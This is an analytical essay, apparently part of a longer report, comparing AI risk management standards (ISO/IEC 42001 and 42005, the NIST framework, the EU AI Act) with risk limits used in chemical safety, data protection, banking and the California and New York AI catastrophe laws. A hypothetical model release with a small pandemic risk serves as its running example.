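ISO/IEC (2025) published a separate guide to impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. It covers when to do an assessment, who is responsible, what to write down and who approves the result, and it includes a template. Companies can't get certified to it, because it contains recommendations rather than requirements.

According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42005, a company that uses the assessment to understand its effects on individuals and societies can include those effects in its "overall organizational risk assessment". Its governing body can also use this information to check that its AI systems fit the company's values and goals. In both cases, the company uses information about outsiders to make a decision by its own standards.

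The January 2025 final draft of the ISO/IEC guide lists a company's risk appetite among the factors that can shape how the company does the assessment. A company may also use a short preliminary check to decide which systems need a full assessment, as long as it documents what it counts as "high-risk".

The draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". This fits a patient who trusts a chatbot's diagnosis too much, but it fits a terrorist badly, since developers don't design models for terrorists. He is arguably an intended user, because he is an ordinary subscriber until he asks about pathogens, and a careful developer would include him anyway under the guide's separate heading for unintended uses. But a developer that wanted to leave him out could argue that the definition doesn't cover him.

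*ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, by the law firm CMS, summarizes the finished guide. The guide says companies should set thresholds for sensitive uses of AI, based on factors such as the law and the expectations of the people concerned. They should also document what happens when a system crosses a threshold, including escalation to more senior staff. CMS recommends the guide to company lawyers as a tool for managing "legal, regulatory, and reputational risk". This is natural for lawyers whose clients are companies, but it turns an assessment of harm to society back into a way of protecting the company.

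An older guide, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps the general standard's structure and adds AI-specific advice, along with annexes on objectives, sources of risk and the life cycle of an AI system. It recommends that companies assess consequences for the business, for individuals and for societies separately. This would prevent one problem with COSO's scale, on which a rating of 5 could mean either a death or the departure of several senior leaders. But the guide keeps ISO 31000's definition of risk, which depends on objectives, and it isn't binding either.

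### An impact assessment for the model release

Suppose the developer in the running example fills in a short impact assessment before releasing its model. For likelihood, it estimates how likely harm is with its safeguards in place.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | Office work, programming, scientific research |
| Unintended use | Somebody gets the model's help in making a pathogen |
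| People affected | Users, and anyone whom a pandemic could reach |
| Expected benefit | A treatment that saves 1,000 lives |
| Possible harm | 100,000 deaths |
| Likelihood of the harm | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safeguards | Training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts |
| Approval | A named executive |

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) lists what a company should examine under ISO/IEC 42001: people's legal position and life opportunities, their physical and psychological well-being, universal human rights, and effects on societies. The pathogen is clearly relevant to the last three. The company should document both positive and negative impacts, so the same form would include the treatment and the deaths. The EU's reporting standards separate positive impacts from negative ones.

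The developer now has an honest description of the danger. Next, it takes the result into its AI risk assessment and compares it with its risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to have such criteria but doesn't specify them. The compliance company Speeki notes that the standard doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risk either. Here are three criteria that a developer might adopt:

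| Criterion for accepting a risk | The release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the company is below $200 million | $2 million | Release |
| Expected lives saved exceed expected deaths | 1,000 against 10 | Release |
| The chance of causing 1,000 deaths is at most one in a million | 1 in 10,000 | Hold back |

An auditor might well reject the financial criterion, because it ignores the consequences for individuals and societies that the developer has to assess. The auditor would have more trouble objecting to the criterion based on lives saved, which counts every death at full value and which plenty of thoughtful people would defend. So the developer can take the impact on society seriously, satisfy its own criteria and release the model.

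Finally, the developer decides how to treat the risk. It can decline to release the model, or it can add safeguards and have designated managers accept the remaining risk. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prohibit the release when the impact on society is severe but the company's criteria are met. A developer with the one-in-a-million limit and a developer that counts only lives saved could both be certified under the standard.

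The developer could also change the measured size of the risk by changing how it measures it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many frontier developers have moved from residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards, to marginal risk, the danger their model adds to some baseline, though they don't agree on the baseline. Suppose rival models already create a 0.9-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, and the new release would raise it to 1 in 10,000. The marginal risk is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the total. This is the right number for judging what one release changes. But if every developer treats the others' models as the baseline, each can find that its own model adds little risk while the total keeps growing.

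### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework names three kinds of harm: to people, to organizations and to ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to communities and to society, so a developer using the framework can list deaths as a harm without first translating them into lost revenue.

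NIST explicitly declines to set a risk tolerance. Under one item in its framework, organizations decide how much risk management they need "based on the organization's risk tolerance". In its comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST matches this item to that standard's clauses on risk assessment and treatment.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the framework includes a provision that organizations should safely stop development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, including when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. This is about as close as any general AI standard comes to an instruction not to release a model. However, the framework is voluntary, and a developer has to decide for itself whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe means that a catastrophic risk is "present".

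A second comparison, published by NIST in 2025, sets its AI Risk Management Framework beside ISO/IEC 42005. The framework's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and Manage includes deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead. The comparison has only dashes beside the items under Manage because the ISO/IEC guide has nothing that corresponds to them. An impact assessment provides information for the decision about whether to go ahead, which is made elsewhere.

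Researchers tried early on to get the framework to cover catastrophe. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) proposed that developers look for catastrophic-risk factors when deciding what an assessment should cover. It described its approach as broadly consistent with OECD criteria, which include whether people can choose not to be affected, a choice they don't have in a pandemic. The first risk listed in NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

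The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended revising the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes wouldn't set a risk tolerance for catastrophic harm.

### Why the EU wants different standards

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, without mentioning anyone's objectives. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts this definition with ISO's and notes that the act focuses on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

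The act relies on harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Adopting the existing ISO/IEC standards would have been simplest.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why existing international standards wouldn't work for the act. They tend to protect the objectives of organizations that use AI, and managing risks to those objectives differs fundamentally from managing risks to individuals. They also focus on the organization, while the act regulates products. Documents that contain only recommendations can't create a presumption of conformity with the act, which rules out ISO/IEC 42005 and 23894 as they stand.

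The brief criticizes ISO/IEC 42001 a little too harshly, since the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 does cover effects outside the company. But its main objection still holds, because the results feed into a process that the company runs by its own criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives no presumption of conformity. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that a certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the act.

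The replacements have been slow to write. A joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC has produced a draft on risk management, prEN 18228. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life and explicitly addresses vulnerable people. In October, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described the committee as drafting. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties these standards support until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

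Harmonized standards have long covered products such as toys and machinery, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that until now such standards had never been used to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. This lack of precedent is part of the difficulty. Engineers can test whether a toy's paint contains lead, but it's much less clear what test would show that a system respects human dignity.

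The European draft specifies whose harm counts, but according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. The act has the same gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged acceptable". *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes that phrase from an early text, and similar wording survives. Carnegie Endowment (2024) observes that the provider must make this judgment.

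An authority can later disagree with the provider and order a dangerous product off the market, whereas under a voluntary standard the provider's judgment is final. If the danger is a pathogen, the order may come too late.

Even this may not apply to the release in the running example. The Commission's request for standards covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves out the act's duties for general-purpose models. A separate code of practice covers those duties. Under the harmonized standards, a company that built a recruitment tool on the developer's model would have to manage the risk of unfair rejections. The standards would not cover the pandemic unless it arose from a high-risk system.

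### Which developers hold certificates

Several large developers have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced its certificate, issued by the American audit firm Schellman, in January 2025 and described it as covering its AI management system. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Microsoft's certificates cover products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant.

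The scope of a certificate matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A certificate for a cloud service or an office assistant concerns how the company runs that product, and need not cover the decision to train a more dangerous model or the tests the company runs before selling it.

The agent break-ins of 2026 show that a certified company can still harm outsiders, since Anthropic's came more than a year after it announced its certificate. They are weak evidence against the standard, because no management system prevents every mistake, and a good one helps a company find and correct those that happen. But they should caution customers who read the certificate as a statement about the models.

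Most companies that use the standard worry about more ordinary risks. In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, Adams reports that early adopters named bias, unexplainable or invented outputs, blind trust, intellectual property and leaks of commercial data. He works for the British Standards Institution, which sells standards and certification, but he is candid about the problems. Adopters found that the effects of an AI use on wider society might be unclear, and few had set up new monitoring. When the consultancy StackAware sought certification, its risk assessment mainly found cybersecurity weaknesses, judging by the Cloud Security Alliance's account.

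Most of these lists come from companies that use AI or build modest products with it, so a pandemic would be a strange entry. The lists are weak evidence of what a frontier developer would write, but they do indicate what the standard's auditors spend most of their time looking at. An auditor with a background in information security may be no better able than an accountant to judge the developer's 1-in-10,000 estimate.

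Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that most AI risk frameworks focus on internal compliance and neglect the people harmed. They propose ranking harms using a public database of AI incidents. This would help with harms that have already happened often, such as false accusations of welfare fraud, but not with a pandemic caused with a model's help, because no database contains one.

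### The case for a flexible process

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly say that its critics want a different kind of standard. A standard that applies to a hospital, a bank and a frontier developer can't contain a limit on pandemic risk, just as ISO 9001 can't specify the strength of every bolt. ISO/IEC 42001 gives organizations of any size a common process and brings in an outside auditor. The early adopters Adams describes liked that they could extend controls they already had for quality and information security. A company is more likely to do an impact assessment if the assessment fits into a system its staff already run.

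*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for a new kind of certification, accepts much of this. It considers ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act strong on process and usable as a baseline. But it objects that a system can satisfy all three without anyone showing that the system does good, and that the people most affected by AI have the least say in them.

There is also evidence that standards can change behavior without setting limits. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, sets no limits on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. They tried to account for the possibility that cleaner companies are more likely to seek certification, though that is hard to do completely.

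As with the British rule on publishing greenhouse gas emissions, the result is most encouraging for harms that a company can measure every year. The factories that a good process helped were also in a country that already had legal limits on pollution.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes a similar division for AI, in which ISO/IEC 42001 governs the process and the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or the law. Contracts are little use for catastrophic harm because the people exposed aren't parties to them. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. They found that no regulator had done so for AI and that no developer had explicitly set its own. Developers were setting it implicitly through the safeguards they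 chose, so most outsiders couldn't tell what it was.

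## Risk measures that already count harm to outsiders

Regulators outside AI have set limits on danger to the public for decades. British regulators judge a chemical plant partly by how many of its neighbors an accident could kill. In the United States, the Federal Reserve makes a bank hold more capital if its collapse would do more damage to everyone else. Harm to outsiders can therefore be measured, but whether the measure protects anyone depends on who sets the limit and what happens to a company that exceeds it.

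### Counting deaths around a factory

Oil and chemical companies commonly rate harm to people, the environment and assets separately. In the risk matrix that Shell developed and much of the oil industry adopted, the top rating for people, a 5, applies to anything above three deaths. Separate ratings let a manager see whether a 5 means damaged equipment or deaths among the company's neighbors, which COSO's single rating doesn't show. But four deaths and ten thousand get the same rating, and the company decides which ratings it will accept.

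Safety engineers use an F-N curve to separate small accidents from large ones. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the number of accidents per year that kill at least that many people. Each step on either axis is a tenfold increase, so frequent small accidents and very rare large ones fit on one chart. A regulator can draw a limit line on the chart, and a site counts as too dangerous if its curve rises above the line at any point.

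The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, fixed one point of such a line. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from studies of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where oil and gas plants stood close to some 30,000 residents, and from HSE's judgment of what society had been prepared to tolerate there. (Many residents had protested against the plants, so "prepared" is generous.)

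HSE's criterion treats 50 deaths and 100,000 alike. Analysts often extend it into a line on which the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

$$F(N) = \frac{0.01}{N}$$

The Netherlands long used a stricter guideline, *F(N)* = 0.001/*N*², under which an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times as rare. The reasoning is that people mind one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each.

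Suppose the developer in the running example makes one release a year, with its 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people.

| Limit | Highest tolerable frequency for 100,000 deaths | Result for the release |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's single point | 1 in 5,000 a year | Passes, at half the limit |
| HSE's point extended in proportion | 1 in 10 million a year | 1,000 times too risky |
| Dutch guideline | 1 in 10 trillion a year | A billion times too risky |

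Nobody drew these lines with 100,000 deaths in mind, and no engineer could show that anything meets the last one. But the slope of the line matters a great deal for catastrophes.

HSE also limits the risk to each person. For a member of the public, it regards a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the 100,000 deaths could fall on any of the world's eight billion people, the release gives each of them a 1-in-800-million chance of dying. That is far below the broadly acceptable threshold, so only a limit on how many people may die together could rule out the release.

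### What British inspectors enforce

HSE has been reluctant to enforce a limit on mass deaths. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances, says HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in "purely societally based" risks, meaning those that are a problem only because so many people could die at once. The guidance says companies should voluntarily take cheap or reasonably priced measures in the short term, and that bigger improvements may come when old plant wears out. Brightmine's *R2P2* notes that the 2001 document sets out how HSE makes its own decisions and does not tell companies what they must do.

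Since 1974, British employers have had a legal duty to reduce risks to the public, as well as to workers, as far as is reasonably practicable, but the duty sets no numerical limit. This standard is usually called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The COMAH regulations also require the operator of a dangerous site to show that it has taken all necessary measures against major accidents, and HSE has its assessors check the risk to people both on and off the site.

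The duty can change a decision. Suppose the leak from the chemical tank has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 20 people, and leave out the fisheries, which safety law doesn't protect. At $1.5 million per life, the expected loss of life is worth $3 million, and the manufacturer expects to lose $1 million itself. A new tank costs $5 million. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would keep the old one, even with the dead counted in full. Under ALARP the manufacturer has to replace it, because $5 million isn't grossly more than $4 million. (HSE has never fixed the multiple, but analysts often use figures between 2 and 10.)

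The same duty would probably let the AI release go ahead. Ten expected deaths at $1.5 million each come to $15 million, and cancelling the release would give up $3 billion of revenue, 200 times as much. The developer would have to buy any safeguard it could reasonably afford. Only an upper limit on risk could stop the release, and HSE chose not to enforce that limit for mass deaths.

AI Frontiers also argues that industries where technology changes slowly, such as nuclear power, are probably the wrong place to look for techniques that suit AI. This is a fair warning about estimates of how often failures happen, which engineers base on long records of failed valves and pipes, but a limit on deaths still applies when the technology changes.

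Publishing a limit also lets outsiders challenge it. HSE first explained its approach to tolerable risk after Sir Frank Layfield, who had run the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that it do so. Some experts thought risk figures were too uncertain for the public to grasp, or that people would rather not know. HSE answered that many people were worried about industrial risks and ought to have an accurate account of them.

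Some evidence suggests that measuring risk to outsiders changes what companies do. After HSE's first study of Canvey Island in 1978, companies there modified their plants, and a second study in 1981 estimated a much lower risk. Part of that drop came from better information, so safety improved by less than the difference between the two estimates.

National accident counts are less encouraging. WiredGov's *Four major accidents at major hazard sites in 2000/01* reports that Britain had four major accidents that year, or one per 277 sites, soon after COMAH took effect. This was about as many as in an average year under the older rules. Four accidents are too few to support a conclusion, as the notice acknowledges.

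### Assessing harm to the people in a database

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to assess risk from the point of view of the person who might suffer. Under Article 35, an organization must complete a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". It must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and list its safeguards. The relevant harms include discrimination, financial loss and damage to the person's reputation, not the organization's.

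France's data protection authority publishes a four-level scale for rating the severity of harm to people, and the organization's earnings don't affect the rating. At the lowest level, people suffer an annoyance, such as having to fill in a form again. At the highest, they suffer consequences they may never overcome, such as death or being unable to work.

The bank whose software wrongly labels several thousand people as fraudsters records a loss of €8 million under the Basel rules, years later. Article 35 requires it to write down, before it switches the software on, that people could lose their mortgages and jobs. If the risk would still be high after safeguards, the bank must consult the data protection regulator, which can forbid the processing. A company that skips a required assessment faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

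No number defines "high", and the company makes the first assessment itself. It can avoid the regulator by concluding that its safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate.

Even so, the requirement has affected AI products. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's regulator said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard a month later, after changing some of what it told users and some of the controls it gave them. In Britain, which kept the same rule after leaving the EU, the regulator threatened action against Snap in October 2023 for poorly assessing the risks of its chatbot My AI, particularly to children. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the regulator accepted it the following May.

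A month's delay and a better document are modest results, and nobody has shown how much safer either chatbot became. But in Google's case, an impact assessment did delay the release of an AI model.

The requirement failed badly at the Dutch tax authority, which kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people it linked to possible fraud. The Dutch regulator fined the authority €3.7 million in 2022, partly because the authority had waited more than a year to ask its privacy officer about the impact assessment. The authority had stopped using the list two years before the fine.

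Article 35 would do little about the pathogen, because the harm to its victims would come from the model's capabilities in biology and would have almost nothing to do with how the developer handles their personal data.

### A voluntary duty of care

Duty of Care Risk Analysis is a voluntary information security standard from the United States. An organization scores what an incident would do to its mission, its own objectives and other people, and uses the highest of the three scores. It also scores the burden of each proposed safeguard to compare it with the harm the safeguard would prevent.

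The idea comes from negligence law. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

The loss includes harm to other people. When all the damage is counted, the old chemical tank's expected cost is twice the price of a new tank, so the manufacturer would be negligent to keep it. An organization that follows the standard makes this comparison before an accident, rather than leaving a court to make it afterwards.

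Under the standard, the remaining risk should be low enough that the people who might be harmed would find it appropriate, but the organization doesn't have to ask them, and it picks the numbers. A guide from the Center for Internet Security, written to fit the standard, has rated impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplied them, and treated a score of 9 or more as unacceptable. The pathogen has an impact of 5, so the developer's staff can accept the risk if they rate its likelihood as 1, which gives a score of 5, but have to act if they rate it as 2, which gives a score of 10.

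No published study seems to have tested whether organizations that use the standard do less harm to others. The method is voluntary, but some American state attorneys general have made it a legal duty for a few companies by including similar requirements in settlements after data breaches.

### Clients, markets and hours without service

Since 2021, EU capital rules for investment firms, such as brokers and asset managers, have separated risk to clients, risk to markets and risk to the firm itself. For risk to clients, a firm has to count 0.02% of the assets it manages and 0.4% of the client money it holds in segregated accounts. A firm with €10 billion under management and €500 million of client money in such accounts would count €4 million. A firm's minimum capital is the highest of three figures: the total for all three kinds of risk, a quarter of its yearly fixed costs, and a fixed legal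 minimum.

Unlike under the Basel rule for operational risk, a firm needs the €4 million even if it has never compensated a client. The charge depends on how many people's savings a mistake could affect, or at least on how large those savings are. It is only a rough proxy for harm. It also covers second parties, and "risk to market" mostly reflects what the firm could lose on its own trades.

British operational resilience rules, which took effect in 2022, come closer to measuring harm. A bank or insurer identifies the services whose failure could cause intolerable harm to consumers or endanger markets. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial companies treat customers, considers harm intolerable if people can't easily recover from it, for example because the company can't restore their finances afterwards. The company then sets an impact tolerance for each service,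 which is the most disruption it will allow and must include a length of time. A bank might decide, for example, that the harm from a disruption to payments becomes intolerable after 24 hours.

When setting the tolerance, the company must assume that the disruption happens, so a manager can't dismiss a failure of the payment system by rating it "rare". Likelihood does matter when the company tests whether it could stay within the tolerance, because the test scenarios only have to be "severe but plausible". An AI developer under such a rule would have to ask what a successful misuse of its model would do to the public, and it couldn't discount that harm by estimating the odds at 1 in 10,000. But it could still leave the pathogen out of its tests as implausible.

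An earlier failure at TSB, a British bank, shows why such rules might help. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system that didn't work properly, and many of them couldn't access their accounts. TSB took about eight months to return to normal and later paid £48.65 million in fines.

Bank outages have continued under the new rules. In March 2025, a parliamentary committee reported that nine large banks and building societies had suffered more than 800 hours of unplanned outages in about two years. Many of these outages may have been within the firms' tolerances, and nobody knows how many hours there would have been without the rules.

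### Setting a bank's capital by the damage it could do

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt millions of people who had never dealt with the banks that failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore directs the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to large banks, and to make them stricter the more a bank could damage the financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) explains how it sets the extra capital, or surcharge, that it requires of the eight US global systemically important banks (GSIBs).

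The method compares each GSIB with a reference bank, one that is large but doesn't pose an outsized danger to the system. Let *H* be the harm that a bank's failure would do to the financial system and *p* the probability that it fails. The aim is to make the expected harm equal:

$$H_{\text{GSIB}} \times p_{\text{GSIB}} = H_{\text{ref}} \times p_{\text{ref}}$$

If a GSIB's failure would do four times the damage of the reference bank's, its probability of failure must be a quarter as high. To find out how much capital that takes, Federal Reserve staff studied the profits and losses of the 50 largest American bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014. Large losses were rarer than small ones in a fairly regular way, which gives

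$$\text{surcharge} = 2.18 \times \ln\left(\frac{H_{\text{GSIB}}}{H_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

in percentage points of risk-weighted assets. A ratio of 4 gives a surcharge of about 3.0 points, which is $30 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of such assets. Each doubling of the harm adds about 1.5 points.

The Federal Reserve needs only the ratio of the harm from a bank's failure to the harm from the reference bank's failure, not either amount in dollars. It estimates this ratio from a score based on factors such as size, complexity and links with other financial companies. JPMorgan Chase scored 857 in 2015 on the stricter of the two scoring methods, and the reference bank scored 100. The formula gives JPMorgan Chase a surcharge of 4.7 percentage points, while the Federal Reserve's bands assign its score a surcharge of 4.5.

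The choice of reference bank is harder to justify by calculation. On the other scoring method, comparing JPMorgan with a bank just at the cut-off for GSIBs gives a surcharge of 2.5 to 3.2 points, while comparing it with a typical $50 billion bank gives 9.6 to 12.4 points. The formula can't determine which comparison is right, because that depends on how much danger the public should have to accept from a bank. Even banks below the cut-off can be dangerous. In March 2023 the US government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, which wasn't a GSIB, because it feared the panic would spread.

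The data are also sparsest for the largest losses. Government rescues kept some losses out of the record, and banks that failed dropped out of the sample. Federal Reserve staff concede that every available method is "highly sensitive to a range of assumptions".

### The same formula for an AI developer

Suppose a regulator accepts the risk from a reference developer whose model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping somebody kill 1,000 people. The developer in the running example has a model that could help kill 100,000, which is 100 times as many, so the probability must be a hundredth as high, or 1 in a million. Its actual probability is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times that limit.

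To apply the formula to real developers, a regulator would need a harm score. The score could combine the number of users, the results of biology tests and whether anyone can download the model. But there is no agreed way to weight these, and nobody has shown that a model with twice the score could do twice the harm. The Federal Reserve assumed that harm rises in proportion to the score for banks, though it suspected that harm rises faster.

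The regulator would also need to know how safeguards change the probability of a catastrophe. The Federal Reserve had 27 years of data on bank profits and losses, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. Capital would also be the wrong safeguard. More capital makes a bank less likely to fail because banks fail by running out of it. Doubling an AI developer's capital would let it pay more compensation after a catastrophe, but wouldn't make its model any less helpful to a terrorist.

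Comparing test results can exaggerate how much safer one developer is than another, so it doesn't replace estimating absolute probabilities. Suppose testers get around one developer's safeguards in 4% of attempts and another's in 1%, which makes the second developer seem four times as safe. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against the weaker safeguards and a 63% chance against the stronger ones, a ratio of only about 1.6.

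Finally, the regulator would need a reference developer whose risk the public already accepts. If it chose the safest frontier developer, the formula would hold the others to that developer's level of risk, even if that level were still far too dangerous. The Federal Reserve has a duty to set such a limit for banks, but no American agency yet has that duty for AI developers.

### How banks responded to the surcharge

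A bank that falls short of the surcharge faces restrictions on dividends and discretionary bonuses. The surcharge should also encourage banks to become less dangerous, since a lower score reduces the capital they must hold, but the evidence for this effect is mixed.

Migueis and Peirce (2025), in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, looked at whether banks slow down risky activities when they are close to a higher surcharge. They used 276 yearly observations of 40 banks around the world. In one version of the analysis, annual growth in holdings of certain securities was 18.7 percentage points lower at banks close to a higher surcharge. Most of the effects were statistically weak or disappeared in other versions, and the two Federal Reserve economists call the evidence limited.

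Several earlier studies they cite found that banks cut back at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, so the banks were managing their scores more than the danger they posed. Another study found that less profitable banks shrank, while profitable ones kept becoming more important to the financial system. But one study found that after the surcharge was introduced, GSIBs became less likely to get into distress, which was its main purpose.

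The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would address the year-end reductions by averaging several measurements over the year. It would also divide most of the weights in the stricter scoring method by 1.2 and then adjust them for economic growth. The argument is that a bank becomes less of a threat if it grows more slowly than the economy.

That is reasonable up to a point, but the banks had also lobbied hard for lower requirements. Schroeder (2026) reports in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* that this and a related proposal would reduce the largest banks' capital by 4.8%. Michael Barr, who had earlier led the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, called the surcharge changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the GSIBs would save around $60 billion in capital. His successor,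 Michelle Bowman, said on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). So a regulator can loosen a limit, much as a company's board can raise its own risk appetite.

### Does the law matter more than the table?

These cases suggest that companies count harm to outsiders when the law requires it and someone other than the company sets the limit, and that the form of the risk table hardly matters.

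| Measure | Unit | Limit | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion | Yearly frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | The regulator, which does not enforce it by itself |
| Data protection impact assessment | Likelihood and severity for people | "High" remaining risk | The company judges, and the regulator can overrule it |
| Duty of Care standard | Score for harm to others | For example, a product of 9 | The company |
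| EU investment-firm rules | Percentage of clients' assets and money | Minimum capital | EU law |
| UK resilience rules | Usually hours of disruption | The most disruption the company will allow | The company, and regulators can challenge it |
| Expected-impact method | Harm relative to a reference bank | Equal expected harm | The Federal Reserve |

The suggestion is right about legal duties. A data protection impact assessment and a Duty of Care analysis look similar on paper because both score possible harm to other people. Google postponed Bard because a regulator could insist on the impact assessment, but nobody outside a company can delay a product because it lacks a Duty of Care analysis.

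After Bhopal, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside audits or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that companies in the program reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The factories with ISO 14001 certificates had outside auditors, and they did improve faster than others. Outside audits therefore seem to help even when the law doesn't require them.

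An external number seems less necessary for everyday harms. Article 35 sets no number but has still delayed a product, while HSE's external number goes unenforced. The difference was that under Article 35 an official could read the company's answer and reject it. For a rare catastrophe the number matters more. An official who objected to the release would have to justify costing the developer $3 billion to prevent ten expected deaths, and would probably lose the argument without an upper limit on mass deaths.

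The form of the table matters too, because the same release passes HSE's limit for individuals but fails a sloping limit on mass deaths. If a law required companies to count deaths among outsiders but let them score risks by multiplying ratings from 1 to 5, rare catastrophes would still rank near the bottom of the list.

These comparisons are rough, because governments mostly regulate dangers that have already hurt people. The bank surcharge followed a financial crisis, and the EU directive behind COMAH is named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. To limit the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic before one has happened, legislators would have to rely on an estimate such as 1 in 10,000, and much of the information behind it would come from the developer they wanted to restrain.

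## Whether a company's risk framework can represent an AI catastrophe

California and New York have passed laws about AI catastrophes before one has happened. Both states define a catastrophe by the harm it does to other people, regardless of the developer's income or assets, but neither limits how likely one may be.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight,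 or evade the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't define "material", so a developer could argue that a 1-in-10,000 chance doesn't qualify.

New York first set a higher threshold than California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered "critical harms" that affected at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) reports that she signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 to align the act more closely with California's, and that enforcement starts on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, uses California's thresholds and drops the original ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical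 harm.

OpenAI has two definitions of catastrophe. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a high bar for "severe harm". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, uses a threshold close to California's and states that the older policy may define catastrophe differently. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, so the higher bar may change.

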